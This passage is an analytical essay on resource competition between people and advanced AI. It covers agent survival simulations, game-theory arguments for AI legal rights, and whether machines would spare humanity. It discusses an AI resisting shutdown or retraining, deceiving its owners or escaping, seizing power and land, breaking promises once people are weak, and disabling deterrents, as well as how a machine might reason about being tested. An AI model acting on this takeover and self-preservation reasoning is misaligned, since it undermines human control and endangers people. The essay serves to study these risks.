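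An agent that earned nothing would run out of units in less than two weeks from the daily charge alone. In the 12 simulations in the main comparison, the agents earned 944 units in total and were charged roughly 3,800, about four times as much. The puzzles could have covered the charges, since the three offered each day were worth 70 units in total and the charges for six agents came to only about 29 units a day. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles across the 12 simulations.

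The agents often helped each other. In those 12 simulations they made 86 gifts and loans of energy, though in two of them they made none. Of these transfers, 34 went to an agent that did not have enough energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it.

They also competed for work. In half of the 12 simulations, the agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, they elected a leader in the same way, but the computer assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real control gave themselves more of the work, and access to puzzles and energy was more unequal. But fewer puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter.

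The standard prompt told the agents to survive, so Zhang and Shang removed that instruction in four simulations. This change made little difference, and agents gave each other about as much emergency help as before. In another four, they still displayed the energy balances, but the balances had no effect and an agent at zero could carry on. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching simulations where energy mattered, and emergency help fell from 12 cases to none.

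In the four simulations where energy had no effect, the agents still competed for puzzles. They held 89 contested elections, and candidates promised work to other agents 36 times. They cannot have been competing to keep themselves running, since nothing threatened to stop them. Perhaps they treated solving puzzles as their assignment, or copied what people do to win elections.

### A want, or a need that the designers built in?

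In both experiments, the designers created the need for energy by making a rule that an agent without energy would stop and telling the agents about it. Transfers collapsed when energy no longer had consequences, which suggests that the agents were responding to that rule, not that they valued energy for its own sake. They may have wanted to keep running as an end in itself, but they may equally have wanted to keep running to finish more puzzles.

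Removing the instruction to survive doesn't settle this, because the agents still knew that an empty balance would end their participation, and a stopped agent can't do any work. A better test would give an agent a task, confirm that it was finished, and then let it pay to keep running with nothing left to do. If it kept paying across many prompts, including some that never mentioned death or games, that would be better evidence that it wanted to keep running. The experimenters would still have to rule out that it was checking its work, like the machine with 32 paperclips.

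A built-in need for resources may be enough to make machines compete with people. If a company required its agents to earn the money for their own electricity, as Xu proposes, the agents would have a reason to outbid other users regardless of what they wanted. The company could remove that reason by paying for the electricity itself and switching the agents off when their work was done.

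## Could people and machines with different wants live by trade, or apart?

If a machine did want things for itself, people could sell it some of them. Someone who owns a desert plot can lease it to a machine that wants to run computers there, and both gain, much as the person with food and the robot with chips did by swapping. This works even if the machine doesn't care about its landlord, as long as it pays the rent and leaves the rest of the landlord's property alone.

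### Law without shared values

Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they liked, cheap goods, demand for their skills and little risk of robbery or murder. They would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should choose robots the same way and prefer capable, law-abiding ones. If robots get what they want mainly through exchanges that both sides accept, he writes, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want."

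Hanson compares the choice people will face once robots are far more capable than they are to picking a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and lives on savings, so she mostly needs neighbours who respect her property. He expects people's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich machine economy.

Hanson allows an exception for congestible goods, which get worse or scarcer as more people use them. You might dislike newcomers who crowd your hiking trails but welcome those who share your taste in food, because more of it will then be sold nearby. He thinks such effects usually matter much less than peace and productivity. That may be true of immigrants and hiking trails, but land and grid capacity are congestible too, and people without savings have no retirement income.

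### Why trade might pay better than attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more worried about violence than about prices. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it if the system's goals don't suit the company. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs.

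| | Machines hold back | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3,000 each | People 0, machines 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, machines 0 | 1,000 each |

People do better by attacking, whatever the machines do. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the machines hold back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the machines attack. The machines face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

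A peace treaty wouldn't prevent conflict between people and machines, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off might not help either, since it benefits machines only by making people worse off. Suppose people can get 3,999 units of value from machines that don't resist. The machines need more than 1,000 of those units to stay peaceful, and people need more than 3,000 to keep their promise. Together they need more than 4,000, so no split would satisfy both.

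Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

They say that if the parties valued future gains less than present ones, trade would generally need more exchanges to win. But if a party is too impatient, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to it than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. For trade to win, the value must fall by less than 0.06% per exchange. A machine that trades every minute could easily be that patient, but one that trades once a year probably wouldn't be.

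Even with contracts, each side is better off attacking if it is sure the other will attack. If long-run trade is worth 10,000, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below five in six. If trade is worth only 6,000, that chance must be below one in two. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing machines that people intend to cooperate.

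Their evidence comes from trade between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to become vastly stronger than the other within a few years.

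Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI that wants independence may deceive its owners or try to escape, and that legal freedom would let it pursue its goals openly instead. But a free AI would still have reason to hide anything illegal. An AI allowed to own a factory, for example, could gain by secretly dumping the factory's waste, so the law would need inspections and penalties, as it does for companies. Salib and Goldstein point out that penalties can work on an AI that owns property, but not on one that has nothing to lose because it already expects to be switched off.

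### Peace at the market price

Giving machines property rights would remove one of the protections in Korinek's model, in which people are safe if machines own no property. A machine with secure property rights would have less reason to seize farmland but could legally buy it.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private. The limit on copying should also slow the growth of machines' demand for resources. It wouldn't stop that growth, because a single machine could still spend its income on more electricity or pay companies to run ordinary software for it.

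People's share could also shrink through bargaining. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so it would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more. If machines instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, they could expect about 90% from fighting, and people could keep at most about 10% without provoking a war. Peace would still be better for both sides, but people would have to live on much less.

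### When taking pays better than buying

*Prefer Law to Values* relies on property rights lasting. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that they won't, because as machines improve, the land and energy that keep a person alive could produce more and more in other uses. As precedents, it cites farming peoples who displaced nomads by force instead of buying their land, and English landowners who enclosed fields and commons that villagers had used. It concludes that "property rights get trampled" when the possible gains in efficiency are large enough.

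The English case is more worrying than the essay suggests, because much of the enclosure was legal. Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, most of them in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Villagers who grazed animals by custom, without a formal right, often received little or no compensation. Few of them could vote for Parliament, and a shared law gave them little protection once the people who controlled it wanted the land.

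According to the essay, Hanson answers that robbing people would soon lead machines to fight each other for resources. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* develops this idea by treating law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A machine that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a majority of the group, weighted by power, before anyone reported the plot. If the plot succeeded, its members would belong to a smaller group with experience of robbing minorities, and many of them would have to fear being robbed next.

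The fear of setting a precedent for robbery protects people less when they own more. Suppose a machine owns 100 and would get another 5 from robbing people. It gains only if the precedent adds less than about a 5% chance of losing everything later. If its share of the loot were 100, it would gain at any risk below 50%. So people would be safer owning a small part of an enormous machine economy, which might still be enough for a comfortable life. The dangerous time would come earlier, when machines were already strong but people still owned most of the wealth.

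*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* replies that machines would have little to gain from robbing each other. Machines can adopt each other's improvements but people can't, so most of the gain would come from taking people's resources. Machines could therefore rob people without going on to rob each other, just as English landowners enclosed the commons without going on to seize one another's estates.

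*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts part of this. When there is an obvious line between the victims and everyone else, potential looters can expect support from their own side, and the robbery looks like an exception that won't be repeated. The essay therefore favours blurring the line, with many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures living under the same law.

That advice conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's list of rights to withhold, which would draw a clear legal line between people and machines. The limit on copying is probably justified despite this conflict, since without it machines could quickly become numerous enough to form a majority by themselves. Whether withholding privacy is also justified is less clear.

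### Having something to sell

Trade also requires people to have something that machines value. People could begin by selling land and other resources, but they can sell each only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace then depends on machines still wanting human work.

Salib and Goldstein rely here on Smith's argument about comparative advantage, including his exception for energy. Their example is an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that its chips can search for more primes. If it is short of energy, it would do the work itself rather than use energy to keep people alive. They think it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark."

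They add that a very capable machine might end the energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. Fusion could supply plenty of energy, but all the energy that machines use on Earth eventually turns into heat. If machines used about 60 times as much energy as humanity does today, the extra heat would equal roughly 1% of the sunlight that the planet absorbs. That would warm the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Even with unlimited fuel, people and machines would therefore share a limit on how much energy they could use without overheating the planet.

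Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, studied an economy in which some agents are much better suppliers than others. A fixed amount of money circulates among the agents, and each decides how to split its spending between its own products and those of others. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own products, but it gets back what it spends elsewhere only if others buy from it.

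Suppose a woman gets 10 units of benefit per dollar spent on her own products and 15 per dollar spent on a machine's, while the machine spends all its money on hers. If she buys everything from the machine, each of them holds half the money on average, so she gets half of 15, or 7.5, for each dollar in the economy. If she buys only from herself, she ends up with all the money and gets 10. Buying everything from the machine is worthwhile only if its products give her at least 20 units per dollar. Cai and colleagues show that trade between two agents requires each to get at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Even then, having no trade remains stable, because neither agent gains by being the only one that buys.

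They also consider a case with two AIs and two people, in which every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs then buy only from themselves and each other. People also trade only among themselves, because any money they spent on an AI's services would never come back to them. The AIs' abilities are of no use to people because people have no way to earn the money to pay for them.

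But the model by Cai and colleagues fixes how much benefit a dollar buys from each seller, so people can't attract customers by charging less. In ordinary trade, they would cut their prices until some of their work was worth buying, and comparative advantage works through such price changes. The paper also leaves different kinds of products to future work, although these differences make trade attractive when people and machines want different things. The result applies to people who offer worse value in everything and can't lower their prices. Even lowering prices might not be enough if a machine would pay less for a day's work than a person needs to live on.

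People in this model are no worse off than if the AIs didn't exist, because the model includes no land or electricity for the two groups to compete for. A real machine economy could buy up farmland even if it had no use for human work.

### Living apart

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to leave people alone, mainly because people won't interest them. He has argued that intelligent beings mostly care about others like themselves, so advanced AIs would care mostly about one another. He also expects most of them to move into space, which is hostile to people but suits robots and has far more sunlight and materials than Earth.

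Schmidhuber has compared people's future position to that of ants, which most people ignore. The comparison is only partly comforting, because builders pour concrete over ants' nests even though they don't hate ants.

Contributors to an online forum about AI have discussed a similar outcome, which they call a "separation equilibrium", in which machines come to value things that people hardly use and the two economies gradually become separate. The argument is that more intelligent beings value different things from less intelligent ones, just as people care about money and jokes while bacteria need carbon. People could encourage the separation by giving up materials that machines want, perhaps by building aircraft from wood composites instead of aluminium.

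One objection is that people's more refined tastes haven't reduced their need for raw materials. People farm and mine on an enormous scale, partly to support lives spent pursuing things like money and humor.

Machines would also begin on Earth, where the factories, power lines and mines already are. Suppose a unit of energy costs 1 on Earth and 5 in space. Machine owners would build on Earth until their demand pushed the price here up to 5, and then start building in space. People would be paying five times as much for energy, even though space had more than anyone could use. The price of a resource on Earth could rise until it matched the cost of getting that resource from space, but no higher.

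If that cost fell to 1, machines would have no reason to outbid people for energy. This is conceivable, because a solar panel in space can collect several times as much energy as one on the ground. But building the first rockets and space factories would require materials and energy from Earth, so the move into space would increase competition before reducing it.

Supporters of separation accept that it could fail at this early stage. They point out that Earth only has to be more trouble to exploit than other places for machines to use those places first. That would delay the machines' use of Earth, but for how long depends on how fast they multiply and whether they ever have enough resources.

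### One part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, discussed the most generous version of this hope in a 2024 essay. In this version, machines that had spread through the solar system and surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

The cost is easy to work out. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and Earth blocks a small disc of it. If *r* is Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometres) and *d* its distance from the Sun (about 150 million kilometres), then

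Earth's share of the sunlight = π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²

This comes to about one part in 2.2 billion. It seems natural to conclude that such rich machines would surely spare people that much.

Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same fraction of a fortune he put at $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but that doesn't give him a reason to send a stranger the money. Likewise, a machine needs some reason to spare people, however little energy that takes. If it places no value on people, it gains a tiny amount of energy by closing the gap and loses nothing it cares about.

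Also, a machine would be giving up little by leaving Earth its sunlight only if it already had the rest of the Sun's output. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than a million times the power the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. For machines still confined to Earth, this would be most of the energy within easy reach. They might cover farmland with solar collectors, even if they would willingly leave a gap for Earth's sunlight once they had collectors around the Sun.

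Machines would give up more by sparing Earth than by letting sunlight reach it. They would need material to build solar collectors, and Earth contains about half the material in the four inner planets. They could use Mercury or the asteroids first, but Earth is a large part of the material nearby.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics reply that machines would need to care about people only slightly. A machine willing to give up one part in a billion of its resources to keep people alive would be offering more than twice the share needed to leave Earth its sunlight. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that machines shaped by people could plausibly care this much. People have set aside more than a tenth of the world's land for nature, although few of them think about wildlife often.

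A machine that cared only slightly about people might try to satisfy that concern using as few resources as possible. It could keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, or store records of everyone and use the planet for something else. Nature reserves have a similar weakness, because people protect the animals inside them but also decide how many there should be and where they may live. To be safe, people would need machines to care about what people want, which demands more than wanting some of them to survive.

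Others reply that a machine with no concern for people might still bargain with them. If attacking people carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, avoiding that risk would be worth about 2,200 times as much to the machine as Earth's sunlight. The machine should therefore be willing to promise people that sunlight in return for peace, as long as they could still fight back.

But the machine would have to keep the promise after people could no longer threaten it. By then it might see a risk in letting them live freely, because they could build a rival machine. If that risk were also one in a million, the machine would, by the same calculation, do better to kill people, or at least take away their computers.

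Salib and Goldstein briefly mention a way to discourage machines from breaking a promise. People could build a system that would destroy resources valuable to machines if the machines took over. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Such a system would protect people only until machines learned to disable it, and an accident could destroy resources both sides needed.

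Another suggestion is that the machine can't be certain nobody is watching. It might be in a test, or it might one day meet a more powerful civilisation that cares how it treated people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything as punishment would again justify leaving people the sunlight. But the machine might think an observer was just as likely to punish it for wasting energy on people, and then the two possibilities would cancel out. It would need evidence of what the observer wanted, which people have no obvious way to provide.
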